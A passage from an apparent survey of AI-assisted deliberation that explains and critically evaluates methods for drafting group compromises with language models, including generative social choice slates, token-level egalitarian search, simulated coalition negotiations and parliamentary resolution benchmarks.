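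No real person ranked the statements in these experiments, but Chooi and colleagues found that the voting rules performed in the same order on real rankings, including those from the Eurovision Song Contest, Polish local elections and participants in the Habermas Machine study. This supports the comparison between the rules, but it doesn't show that people regard a statement with a low critical epsilon as common ground.

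### Several statements instead of one

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, protect minorities differently. Their system returns a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The slate must satisfy balanced justified representation, which means that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating the statements assigned to them below that level.

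If a program could write ideal statements and predict ratings perfectly, a simple procedure would satisfy this condition. The program finds the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats with the remaining people. Suppose 20 people would all give some statement a 5. When the program first assigns a statement to any of them, all 20 are still unassigned, so it could choose the statement they all rate 5. The statement it does choose must therefore have a twentieth-highest rating of at least 5, so anyone assigned to it rates it at least 5.

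The condition favours specific statements over bland ones. Suppose two people will receive a slate of two statements. Each has a favourite that she rates 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate a vaguer statement 2. The slate should contain the two favourites. But if the two people need a single rule that applies to both, the vaguer statement is the better choice.

In August 2024, for a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested the method on opinions about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents, matched to the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants explained their views in writing and rated five example statements. GPT-4o predicted ratings and wrote the new statements. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 87% of the time. The resulting slate had three statements supporting abortion rights, one opposing them, and one that combined discomfort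 with abortion and support for its legality in cases of special hardship.

A second sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". The mean rating was 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6.

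GPT-4o did nearly as well when Fish and colleagues gave it all the answers and asked for five statements. That slate had a mean rating of 5.15, and 78 people chose one of the two top ratings. The more elaborate procedure added little on this topic, although it has a guarantee if the model performs its steps correctly. The high ratings depend on matching people to statements. Across all ten statements from the two slates, the mean rating was only 2.74, so the study is not evidence that 84% would have endorsed any single text.

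*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the majority's opinion gets nine tenths of the words. The paper also shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If the model can misjudge ratings by one point and finds statements with only 80% of the possible support, the guarantee covers only groups at least 1.25 times the usual size whose members would all gain more than two points.

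Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the alternatives scored between 2.5 and 3.3. GPT-4o gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the ratings in the abortion study.

### When to prefer a slate

A slate is the better choice when the group wants to know what its members think, or when it can keep several texts side by side, for example as options for a later vote. It is also useful when the members are too divided for any single text, because it can show the opposing positions. Even in such a divided group, a single statement can have a low critical epsilon. Suppose 100 voters form two camps of 50, and each camp has 50 statements that it prefers to all of the other camp's. The first camp's statement that the second camp dislikes least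 still ranks below all 50 of the second camp's own. Those 50 are exactly half of the statements, but a bloc of half the voters can block a statement only if it prefers more than half of the statements to it. So this statement has a critical epsilon of zero.

When one text has to bind everybody, the group needs a compromise. The cooperative's common room, for example, can't close at both ten and midnight. A slate of statements could still help before anyone drafts the rule, because a statement written for Eva would probably mention the noise.

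## Writing a compromise word by word for the least satisfied member

The Schulze method and the proportional veto core that Chooi and colleagues recommend both choose among finished drafts. If no draft mentions the music, neither can help Eva. Blair and Larson use the members' preferences earlier, while the program is still writing. At each token, the program evaluates the text so far from the point of view of the member who likes it least.

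The method uses a language model in two roles. As the writer, the model gets the issue and everyone's opinions, and proposes the most likely next tokens. It also represents each member in turn, using a prompt that contains only that member's opinion and an instruction to write a short statement reflecting that opinion alone. The program doesn't generate these statements, and uses each member's prompt only to read the probability that the model assigns to each token the writer proposes.

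A complete text is a path through the tree of possible tokens. A member's utility for a text X is the probability that her model would have written all of it:

Uᵢ(X) = πᵢ(a₁) × πᵢ(a₂) × … × πᵢ(aₗ)

where πᵢ(aₜ) is the probability that member i's model gives to token aₜ after the tokens before it. In practice the program adds up logarithms, because the product soon becomes tiny:

log Uᵢ(X) = Σₜ log πᵢ(aₜ)

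The egalitarian welfare of the text is then minᵢ log Uᵢ(X).

Suppose only Ada and Eva are deciding, and the text begins "The room closes at". Ada's model gives "midnight" a probability of 0.5, "ten" 0.4 and "six" 0.1. Eva's gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. After "ten", the text can continue with music until seven or music until ten. Ada's model gives each 0.5, while Eva's gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

| Text | Ada | Eva | Lower value |
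|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten, music until seven | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ten, music until ten | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Six | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The music clause wins. (The numbers in Blair and Larson's own toy example, about solar and nuclear power, can't all be probabilities. One member's model gives three alternative continuations 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.4.)

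### A lottery over statements

Blair and Larson's first method gives every text in the tree a probability and draws one at random. It sets the probabilities so as to maximise the Nash welfare, which is the product of the members' expected utilities:

NW(p) = U₁(p) × U₂(p) × … × Uₙ(p), with Uᵢ(p) = Σ p(X) Uᵢ(X)

In the example, the best lottery draws midnight one time in three and the music clause two times in three. Ada and Eva each have an expected utility of 0.3, which gives a product of 0.09. Always choosing the music clause would give 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

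This lottery is in the ex-ante core, where "ex ante" means before the draw. A lottery p is in the core if no group S of the n members can find another lottery p′ such that

(|S|/n) Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for everyone in S, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Ada is half the group, so she can object if half of her best possible utility is more than she gets now. Half of 0.5 is 0.25, which is less than 0.3, so she has no objection to the lottery. She could object to the music clause on its own, because it gives her only 0.2. The text that is best for the least satisfied member is therefore outside the core.

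This definition of the core comes from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018). In the paper's example, half the members of a group have identical preferences, so they should get at least half of the highest utility they could have. The core requires a similar guarantee for every subgroup at once. Without a lottery, this is not always possible. If there are two members and two options, each valued by a different member, choosing either option leaves one member with nothing.

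A lottery p that maximises Nash welfare is in the core. Moving a little probability from p towards another lottery p′ can't raise the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, so the ratio Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p), averaged over all n members, is at most 1. If a group S could block p with p′, everyone in S would have a ratio of at least n/|S|, and someone would have a higher one. Those |S| ratios alone would add up to more than n, so the average would be above 1, which is impossible. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, add that such a lottery gives every member a utility above zero. If several lotteries reach the maximum, each member gets the same utility from all of them.

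The program can also draw a text from the lottery one token at a time. It gives each possible next token the share of the remaining probability that belongs to texts that continue with it, so after "The room closes at" it picks "midnight" a third of the time. Blair and Larson prove that each text is as likely to be produced this way as by drawing a finished text. The fairness therefore comes from a calculation over complete texts, which needs the whole tree. Even with two options per token, there are about 10¹⁵ texts of 50 tokens.

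Blair and Larson make the tree smaller by letting the program choose whole blocks of tokens, which leaves fewer texts. The lottery is still in the core, but only relative to the texts that remain. They compare this to an election, where voters judge the winner against the candidates who ran, though others were eligible.

Restricting the choice to texts in the tree can reduce Nash welfare by any factor. Suppose one text gives both members a utility of 0.9 and another gives both 0.001. If the tree contains only the second, Nash welfare falls from 0.81 to 0.000001, and the factor grows without limit as the second text's utilities approach zero. The lottery still passes the core test because the tree contains no other text for an objecting group to choose. Adding texts to the tree cannot lower Nash welfare.

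Treating probabilities as utilities also makes small differences in wording matter a lot. Suppose a compromise has 40 tokens, and a member's model gives each one a probability 5% lower than that of the matching token in her favourite text. The compromise is then worth 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of her favourite. If this is true for two members, tossing a coin between their favourites gives each an expected value of at least half her favourite's, so the lottery would toss the coin and never draw the compromise. The odds would be fair, but one of the two would still get the other's favourite text.

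### Searching for a single text

Some groups need a single text, such as a housing cooperative that has to announce one closing time rather than a lottery over several. For these groups, Blair and Larson search the tree for the path with the highest egalitarian welfare. They have no theoretical guarantee for this search.

The simplest search would add whichever token is best for the least satisfied member at that moment. Blair and Larson expect such a program to hedge, since vague words offend nobody. They use two less short-sighted methods:

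- **Lookahead** tries out every continuation up to a fixed number of tokens and finds the one with the highest egalitarian welfare. It adds only the first token of that continuation, then looks ahead again. With two options per token and four tokens ahead, it compares 16 full-length continuations at each step.
- **Beam search** keeps several unfinished texts at once, four in the main experiment. It extends each of them by every option, scores the results and keeps the best four.

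Looking ahead lets the program keep a controversial opening if a qualification soon follows. Beam search can miss such texts. For example, if a rule begins "The room stays open late", Eva's model may give that opening such a low probability that the program drops the text before it reaches the clause about music. With both methods, a language model finally removes repetition from the ending and completes or deletes any unfinished sentence.

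### Likelihood as a measure of approval

All of this assumes that people approve of texts to which their models assign a high probability. Blair and Larson tested the assumption on 42 people who had written about their views on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. For each person, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, calculated how probable each statement would be as a paraphrase of the person's opinion. Blair and Larson then compared the order of these probabilities with the order of the ratings.

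The two orders were positively correlated, but Blair and Larson call the correlation "still somewhat low". It was higher when the model saw more of a person's opinion, which suggests that members should write more. The method first appeared in Blair's master's thesis, *Deliberative Machines* (2025), which also describes a program that interviews people about their values before modelling their preferences.

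Longer opinions may not be enough, because a paraphrase test measures what a person would say rather than which compromise she would accept. Eva, for example, asked for the room to close at six. She might gladly vote for a rule that closes it at ten and stops the music at seven, even though that rule is a poor paraphrase of her request.

A second test checked whether a member's opinion changes the probabilities of the right words. Blair and Larson wrote pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one about eating spaghetti and one about eating pancakes. They told the model that it was morning for the user and measured how much this changed each word's probability compared with an empty profile. The largest shift was at "spaghetti" and "pancakes", 4.26 standard deviations above the average for the sentence. The pattern was similar for a vegetarian, for someone in a cold climate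 and for a supporter of stricter gun laws. Gun laws, the only political topic, had the smallest peak, at 2.09. They also had the smallest peak in a second model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, at 1.77.

The program needs this ability to judge a text one token at a time. The test measured the difference in probability from an empty profile, but the search uses the plain probability. Common phrases are probable whatever the member's opinion, so a text can score well just because it uses them.

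Blair and Larson justify their scores with a theory from *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which studies models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In such a model, a text's probability divided by its probability before this training reflects how much people would prefer it. For models without this training, the theory shows only that the probabilities fit some set of preferences. Blair and Larson only prompt their member models, so nothing guarantees that those preferences are Eva's.

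Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that even after training on preferences, scores based on a model's probabilities depended more on the particular tokens than scores from a separate output trained on the same data. The probability-based scores also did worse on paraphrased or translated answers. Raising the score of one answer could even lower that of another with the same meaning.

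### Three questions from the Habermas Machine

The main experiment used written opinions from the Habermas Machine data on three questions, about the state of democracy, Britain's ties to Europe and eating animals. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new statements and also represented the members.

Every extra token lowers the product of probabilities, which would favour short texts. Blair and Larson therefore score a text by its perplexity, which uses the average per token:

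PPLᵢ(X) = exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log πᵢ(aₜ))

where L is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the member's model gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four. The score of the text is the perplexity for the worst-off member, so lower is better.

| Method | Worst member's perplexity | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 35% |
| Lookahead | 4.18 | 24% |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 | 16% |
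| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 | 10% |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 | 6% |

The comparison favours beam search and lookahead, which optimise almost exactly the quantity in the table, using the same model that calculates it. The best-of-four method also selects by this score, but it has only four drafts to choose from. The prompted Habermas Machine, an imitation that runs on Llama, selects by predicted rankings. The original Habermas Machine's statements came from a fine-tuned Chinchilla, and Llama will tend to assign lower probability to another model's phrasing. Blair and Larson mention this as a possible reason for the last result.

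The statements themselves give more reason for doubt. Five people answered the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" One simply answered yes, and another said yes compared with earlier ages. The beam search statement begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". On this question, beam search had an average score of 3.22 and the best of four drafts had 8.57. Yet the best of four acknowledged that many people enjoy more democratic freedom than in the past, which both people who said yes could recognise as their view.

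Averaging over tokens explains how this can happen. Suppose a member's model assigns a probability of 1% to the word "not" in a 40-token text and 40% to each of the other tokens. The text's perplexity is 2.74, compared with 2.5 if "not" also had a probability of 40%. The word reverses the member's opinion but barely changes her score, much as it barely changes an embedding.

The measure also penalises specific proposals. In another test, with 41 opinions from Bowling Green, beam search scored 3.29 with a text about housing, public transport, mental health and better roads. The prompted Habermas Machine scored worse, at 14.08, with a text that proposed traffic cameras and protection for tenants. The models of members who hadn't thought of these proposals assign them a low probability. The music clause could fail for the same reason, since only Eva complained about noise.

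### When another model does the scoring

Blair and Larson's appendix contains a better check. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions, each with fewer than five opinions. Gemma and Llama each scored the statements. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also read each member's opinion and ranked the six methods' statements from that member's point of view. The last column gives each method's worst rank from any member's point of view, averaged over the runs.

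| Method | Perplexity, scored by Gemma | Perplexity, scored by Llama | Worst rank out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search did better than the best of five drafts when Gemma scored its own writing, but clearly worse when Llama scored it. So at least part of its advantage came from finding phrases that Gemma in particular scores highly. In GPT-4.1's rankings, lookahead came last and beam search did about as well as chance, which would give an average worst rank of about 5 for three or four members.

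A wider search didn't reliably help either. When Blair and Larson let beam search keep eight unfinished texts instead of four, Gemma's perplexity rose from 7.84 to 12.56. They suspect that the program discards good texts too early. Rafailov and colleagues found that keeping five unfinished texts improved summaries of Reddit posts, but keeping more made the summaries longer and worse. They take this as a sign that the search was exploiting flaws in the score.

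Writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity for the least satisfied member did best on all three measures. This supports judging drafts by their least satisfied member, but not doing so at every word. GPT-4.1's judgments are also only a proxy for the members' own, because no member of any group rated the new statements. Larger and newer models would probably represent members better than Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but they would need the same check by an independent judge.

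Blair and Larson advise groups not to treat these texts as binding decisions until researchers understand the methods better. They would give the texts back to the members to discuss, as Revel and Pénigaud suggest, hoping to reveal agreement nobody had noticed. In the discussion about democracy, the person who had answered yes could have objected after reading only the first sentence.

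## Simulated parties drafting coalition agreements and parliamentary resolutions

In the simulations by Briman and colleagues, a single sentence represents each member. Political parties provide far more material. They publish manifestos before an election, and parties that govern together usually publish a coalition agreement. Researchers can give the manifestos to simulated parties, let them negotiate, and compare the outcome with the real agreement.

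### Predicting which promises survive

*Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to simulate coalition negotiations. Its dataset, POLCA, contains about 18,800 manifesto statements from the twelve parties in two-party governments that took office between 2011 and 2013 in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal. For each manifesto statement, a program retrieved the most similar statements from the coalition agreement, and GPT-4 then classified whether the agreement included it. GPT-4 classified 13% of the manifesto statements as included in full, 45% in part and 41% not at all.

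The simulated parties had to predict these labels. Each party's model picked a statement from its manifesto and discussed it with the other party for up to three rounds. A model could support or oppose a statement, propose new wording, or offer to accept something it had previously opposed in return for support. In one exchange from the simulated Irish talks, Fine Gael rejected a statement by Labour, then agreed after Labour reworded it.

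Moghimifar and colleagues scored the predictions with a measure called macro F1. For each of the three labels,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right, and R is the share of the statements with that label that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over the three labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing would score about 31.

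When GPT-3.5 played the parties, the average score over the twelve manifestos was 46.5, compared with 45.7 when it guessed the label of each statement without any negotiation. Moghimifar and colleagues describe the plain guesses as worse, but the guesses scored higher for five of the twelve parties. So the negotiation added almost nothing, even though the negotiating models received feedback based on how well their results matched the real agreement. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and a current model might do better with or without negotiating, but it would still be predicting GPT-4's labels, which no political scientist checked.

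### Training a model to argue for a party

POLCA's parties only negotiate over promises one at a time, whereas those in *Digital Pantheon*, the simulation by Van Mulders and colleagues, write an agreement. The simulation covers the talks after the 2019 Flemish election, when the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed a government with 70 of the 124 seats in parliament.

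Ordinary assistant models are poor at representing a political party because their developers train them to be balanced and agreeable. A prompt can give such a model a party's tone, but under pressure it tends to go back to explaining both sides or to agree with the other parties. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) had the same problem in *Llama meets EU* when they studied European parties with Llama 2, which Meta had trained to give socially unbiased answers. They trained it further on the parties' speeches.

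*Can LLMs deliberate?* reports on 1,980 simulated discussions, each among five models, on topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions scored about as high for quality as human ones (2.94 against 2.98), but they scored 6.5 for diversity of perspectives, against 18.8 for people. Three simulated parties could therefore hold a convincing debate even if they all had much the same moderate views.

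Van Mulders and colleagues trained a separate version of Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, for each party. They first split each party's manifesto into passages. For every promise in a passage, an unmodified Gemma wrote a question that a citizen might ask, an answer defending the party's position, and an answer that opposed that position or took none. For a promise not to force schools to merge, the question might be whether a village school can stay independent.

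In the first stage of training, the model learned to give the party's answers. This raises their probability but does little to suppress the neutral answers that the model already favours. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses both answers. It gives an answer y the score

s(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the model in training and π₀(y) is its probability before this stage. Training then raises P, the probability of preferring the party's answer to the other one. P follows from the difference between the two scores, by the same formula as in the Habermas Machine's reward model.

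Van Mulders and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the party's answer and halves that of the other answer, P rises only from 0.5 to 0.53, so training keeps widening the gap between the two probabilities.

During the talks, each party's model also searches its own manifesto before it speaks and receives up to five relevant passages. This is meant to stop it from giving away a core promise or inventing a position. (Van Mulders and colleagues give the cut-off for these passages as a cosine similarity below 0.51, which would exclude the most relevant ones. They presumably mean a distance.)

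### Four rounds with a formateur

The formateur is the party that leads the talks, by convention the largest. In the simulation, the N-VA model has this role and is instructed to act as a neutral and realistic broker. For each of 22 policy areas, the parties present their positions and red lines. The formateur then drafts an interim agreement and refines it over four rounds. Further rounds added little in preliminary runs.

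The formateur also receives each party's Banzhaf index, which measures how often a party could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving. Each of the three parties in the actual government could do this. Without Open Vld, the smallest with 16 seats, the other two had only 54 of the 63 seats needed for a majority. A larger party has a higher index because of the other coalitions it could join.

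In early tests, Van Mulders and colleagues used a Gemma model without party training as the formateur, and it favoured the moderate parties even when it was given the indices. The pull towards neutrality that makes an assistant a weak partisan would explain this, because moderate positions are the easiest for it to present as fair. The party-trained formateur followed the indices better, though Van Mulders and colleagues don't report numbers for either model. But it was trained to argue for N-VA, and they haven't yet tried a formateur trained for another party.

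### Following one clause

One clause in the simulated agreement guarantees no forced school mergers. To find out where the clauses came from, Van Mulders and colleagues gave another language model, Qwen3.6, the manifesto passages, the parties' opening positions and the final text. Qwen traced the guarantee word for word to N-VA's manifesto. This is a case of direct lineage, because the promise did not change during the talks.

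The clause would count as diluted if the parties had exempted the smallest schools from the guarantee, and as synthesised if they had combined it with a competing demand from CD&V's manifesto. The remaining two labels are for errors. A pipeline artefact appears in a party's opening position but not in its manifesto, and an orphan first appears in the final agreement. One orphan was a target of spending 1.15% of gross national product on education, which no party had asked for and which isn't in the real agreement.

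Qwen also compared every clause with the agreement that the real parties adopted in 2019. The table combines three runs of the simulation.

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | Present in real agreement | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Diluted | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Synthesised | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Pipeline artefact | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
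| Orphan | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
| All clauses | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

Direct and diluted clauses, which are based on a single party's manifesto, make up 57.4% of the agreement. Another 13.7% are syntheses, and the remaining 28.9% are errors. That is a high error rate for a mediator, since the members would have to find and remove more than a quarter of the text before discussing the rest.

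### Who won the simulated talks?

Van Mulders and colleagues also use the labels to measure influence. A party gets 3 points for each of its direct clauses, 2 for each of its diluted clauses, and 1 for each synthesised clause it contributed to, while errors score zero. N-VA therefore gets 3 points for the guarantee about school mergers.

| Party | Share of influence | Share of the coalition's seats |
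|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

The ranking was the same in all three runs. (The points also suggest that the agreements are shorter than they look. Van Mulders and colleagues report about 876 classified clauses per run, of which the direct ones alone should earn 1,150 points, but the three parties together have only about 860. The numbers fit if the 876 counts every clause twice, because Qwen labelled each run twice. An agreement would then have about 440 clauses, or 20 per policy area.)

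N-VA's lead depends partly on how points are assigned. About three quarters of its score comes from direct clauses, while Open Vld relies most on syntheses, so giving syntheses more points would narrow the gap. A clause about animal welfare also counts as much as one about education. A party loses no points when the agreement contains something it had promised to prevent, so its influence score could be high even if its members would reject the agreement.

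### Is a good compromise one that resembles a real deal?

The real agreement has a clear advantage as a standard because all three parties adopted it. A simulated clause that matches it is similar to something the parties accepted as part of a larger package. About 46% of the simulated clauses matched at least partly.

The match was best in education, where 23% of the simulated clauses were present in the real agreement and 52% were partly present. It was worst in finance, at 1% and 27%. In the real agreement's finance chapter, Vlaamse Regering's *RA financien en begroting*, the Flemish government promises €1.65 billion of extra investment over five years. The simulated parties often made up their own budgets, percentages and deadlines for such details. In the real agreement's introduction, Vlaamse Regering's *Inleiding regeerakkoord*, the government requires jobseekers to sign an agreement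 on a personal path to work after three months. A simulated clause that set the same requirement after six months would count as partly present.

Some clauses were the opposite of the real policy. One would have strengthened Unia, a Belgian anti-discrimination body that the real agreement winds down. Another made the means test for social housing voluntary instead of compulsory. Van Mulders and colleagues mention these cases while discussing partial matches, but say their scheme records contradictions as absent, so it is unclear whether any of the 35.9% are contradictions.

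The 46% would be easier to interpret if Van Mulders and colleagues reported how often the Flemish parties' original promises appear in the 2019 agreement. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the simulated negotiation brought the text closer to the agreement than copying the manifestos would have. If a full match counts as 1 and a partial match as 0.5, the simulated clauses score 0.28 on average and the direct ones 0.33. Untouched manifesto statements in POLCA score 0.36, but that figure comes from other countries and from GPT-4's labels, so it doesn't prove that the simulated negotiation made the match worse.

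Even a perfect match with the signed agreement would be an odd goal for a mediator, because parties can usually accept more than one agreement and the one they signed may not be the best. Suppose the housing cooperative had settled on closing at half past ten because nobody thought of the music. A mediator that then proposed closing at ten and stopping the music at seven would fail this test, although all five members prefer its proposal to the old rule. A partial match can also make a draft look better than it is. A party may have accepted a clause it disliked only because of another clause, so it might reject a draft that includes only the first.

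No human checked the labels. Van Mulders and colleagues had Qwen label each run twice, and the share of clauses present in the real agreement differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The labels of individual clauses did change, though, and a consistent share can still be wrong. Qwen also judged both where a clause came from and whether it matched the real agreement. If it counts vague clauses as matches too readily in both comparisons, this alone would make traceable clauses seem more likely to appear in the real agreement. Van Mulders and colleagues suggest having experts check a sample.

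The models' training data may also have included the Flemish agreement, since Gemma 3 appeared in 2025, more than five years after it. But the model can't have memorized much of the agreement, because only 9.9% of the clauses were fully present.

### Resolutions for an invented balance of power

The 2019 agreement shows what three parties accepted with the seats they held. *PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models under many balances of power for which no real agreements exist. It therefore replaces the historical comparison with a judge, GPT-4o mini, which predicts how each party would vote on a draft.

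They started from 2,225 European Parliament records from 2009 to 2022, each with a debate, a resolution and the votes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, condensed the debates into short statements of each party's position. Each test includes two, four or six parties, chosen for their disagreement in the real vote, and gives them random shares of the seats. The model under test reads their positions and drafts a resolution. The judge then gives every party a score uᵢ from 0 to 9, which stands for the share of its members who would vote in favour, in steps of ten percentage points. With wᵢ for a party's share of the seats, the total is

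u = Σ wᵢuᵢ

The models draft for one of five goals:

- **Simple majority:** u must be at least 5.
- **Two-thirds majority:** u must be at least 6.67.
- **Veto:** u must be at least 5, and one randomly chosen party must score at least 6.
- **Egalitarian welfare:** the score of the least satisfied party should be as high as possible.
- **Total satisfaction:** the sum of the parties' scores should be as high as possible.

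In an example about falling milk prices, the Greens hold half the seats, the conservative EPP and the Left hold a fifth each, and the Eurosceptic EFD holds a tenth. The draft gets support from 50% of the Greens, 90% of the EPP, 70% of the Left and 30% of the EFD. That adds up to 25 + 18 + 14 + 3 = 60% of the parliament, which is enough for a simple majority but not for a two-thirds majority.

The table shows the results with four parties. The first three columns of numbers give the share of drafts that passed, and the other two give scores from 0 to 9. The first two rows are baselines that use one party's position as the resolution.

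| Drafter | Simple majority | Two thirds | Veto | Lowest party score | Average party score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a random party | 53% | 20% | 35% | 2.01 | 4.78 |
| Position of the largest party | 74% | 37% | 44% | 2.02 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 45% | 55% | 3.42 | 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 39% | 55% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82% | 47% | 57% | 3.46 | 6.39 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 57% | 62% | 3.80 | 6.62 |
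| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 57% | 64% | 3.78 | 6.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 57% | 66% | 3.91 | 6.56 |

All six models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher, so the pattern across the columns is more informative than the scores themselves. The models usually find a majority, but even when instructed to help the worst-off party, they leave it with a score below 4 out of 9. With six parties, that party's best score falls to 3.51, because there are more parties to leave out. Results also vary by topic, with GPT-4o's drafts reaching a two-thirds majority in 74% of four-party cases on fisheries, compared with 49% on foreign and security policy.

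### Why the drafts favour the largest party

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the largest party and fail to unite the smaller ones. They calculate the ratio between the largest party's contribution to the vote and that of the other parties. This ratio was between 0.91 and 0.95 for all six models in drafts that passed, and between 0.58 and 0.67 in drafts that failed.

Party size accounts for part of this difference. In the example about milk prices, raising support among the Greens from 50% to 64% would be enough for a two-thirds majority, while getting the same result from the EFD would require winning over every EFD member. Drafts that please the largest party will therefore pass more often, whoever writes them. Adopting that party's position wins a simple majority in 74% of the four-party cases.

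The prompt also contributes. When the goal is to pass a resolution, it instructs the model to reflect each party's position in proportion to its seats, so a model that gives the largest party the most is following instructions. To show that models neglect coalitions of small parties, Zhang and colleagues would need to remove this instruction and pick cases in which the small parties could pass a resolution on their own.

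A group that asks a model mediator only for a text that will pass may well get one based mainly on its largest faction's positions. The weak scores for the worst-off party suggest that asking for fairness in the prompt helps only somewhat.

### What the judge rewards

The simulation calculates a party's vote from the average of two ratings, instead of having the judge estimate the vote directly. The judge rates, from 0 to 9, how well the resolution implements the party's position and how feasible the resolution is. For the feasibility rating, the judge is instructed to ignore whether the text agrees with the party. If a draft gets a 2 for implementing the party's position and an 8 for feasibility, the party's score is 5, and the simulation counts half the party's members as voting in favour.

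The first question has the opposite problem, because a text can earn 7 or more only if it addresses every point the party raised, "without any dilution or compromise". If Eva were a party, the rule that closes the common room at ten and stops the music at seven could earn at most 6 on this question, because she asked for the room to close at six. She would still vote for the rule because she prefers it to the present one. The judge never compares a draft with the status quo, so it can't identify drafts that give a party less than it wants but more than it has.

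In the first of two tests of the judge, Zhang and colleagues had it score real resolutions and compared its scores with the real votes in about 41,800 cases. The correlation was 0.83, and the scores were off by 1.36 points on average. But the positions given to the judge already contained strong hints about the votes. When DeepSeek-R1 summarised a party's position, it also received the party's actual vote as a score. The researchers instructed it to use phrases such as "fully endorses" at the top of the scale and "rejects" at the bottom, and to turn supportive parties' criticisms into suggestions for improvement. Some words were later replaced with synonyms, but the tone remained, so a judge could do well in this test by detecting whether a party sounded pleased.

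For the other test, 20 people scored 100 resolutions written by models, with three people rating each. Half of the raters had a background in AI, and the other half were law students. The judge's scores differed from theirs by 1.61 points on average. Zhang and colleagues add that 72% of the differences were within one standard deviation, but this share is about 68% for any errors that follow a bell curve, however large they are. The raters used the judge's own criteria, alignment and feasibility, so their scores can show whether GPT-4o mini applies these criteria much as people do, but not whether a party would vote for the text.

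## AI mediators in running negotiations, with simulated parties and real groups

A mediator that joins a live discussion has to decide when to speak as well as what to propose. Suppose the members of the housing cooperative are arguing in a group chat. If the mediator suggests stopping the music at seven before Eva has mentioned the noise, the others will see only a loss. If it waits until Eva has left the chat in anger, the suggestion comes too late. If it comments on every message, the members may start to ignore it.

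### Deciding when to interrupt

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a test environment for AI mediators in ongoing negotiations. It uses six training cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, with three to six parties each. In one, a health insurer and a drug company negotiate the price of a new antidepressant. In another, four states, an environment ministry and a river authority argue over water in a drought. Every issue has two to five options, which each party ranks before the talks.

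Claude Sonnet 4 plays the parties. Before each turn, every party privately writes some thoughts, and a program scores how strongly the party is motivated to speak. The party with the highest score speaks, unless the mediator takes the turn.

Liu and colleagues compare two mediators. The generic one speaks when the discussion has stalled, drifted or become confused, and stays silent when in doubt. The "socially intelligent" one looks for differing views of the facts, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. It has to name the people involved, and it rates from 1 to 5 how strongly it should step in. If the rating passes a threshold, it considers three possible responses, drawing on mediation styles such as asking open questions or suggesting terms, and uses the best one. (*SoCRATES* (2026), a newer benchmark, also uses one prompt to decide whether to speak and another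 to write the message.)

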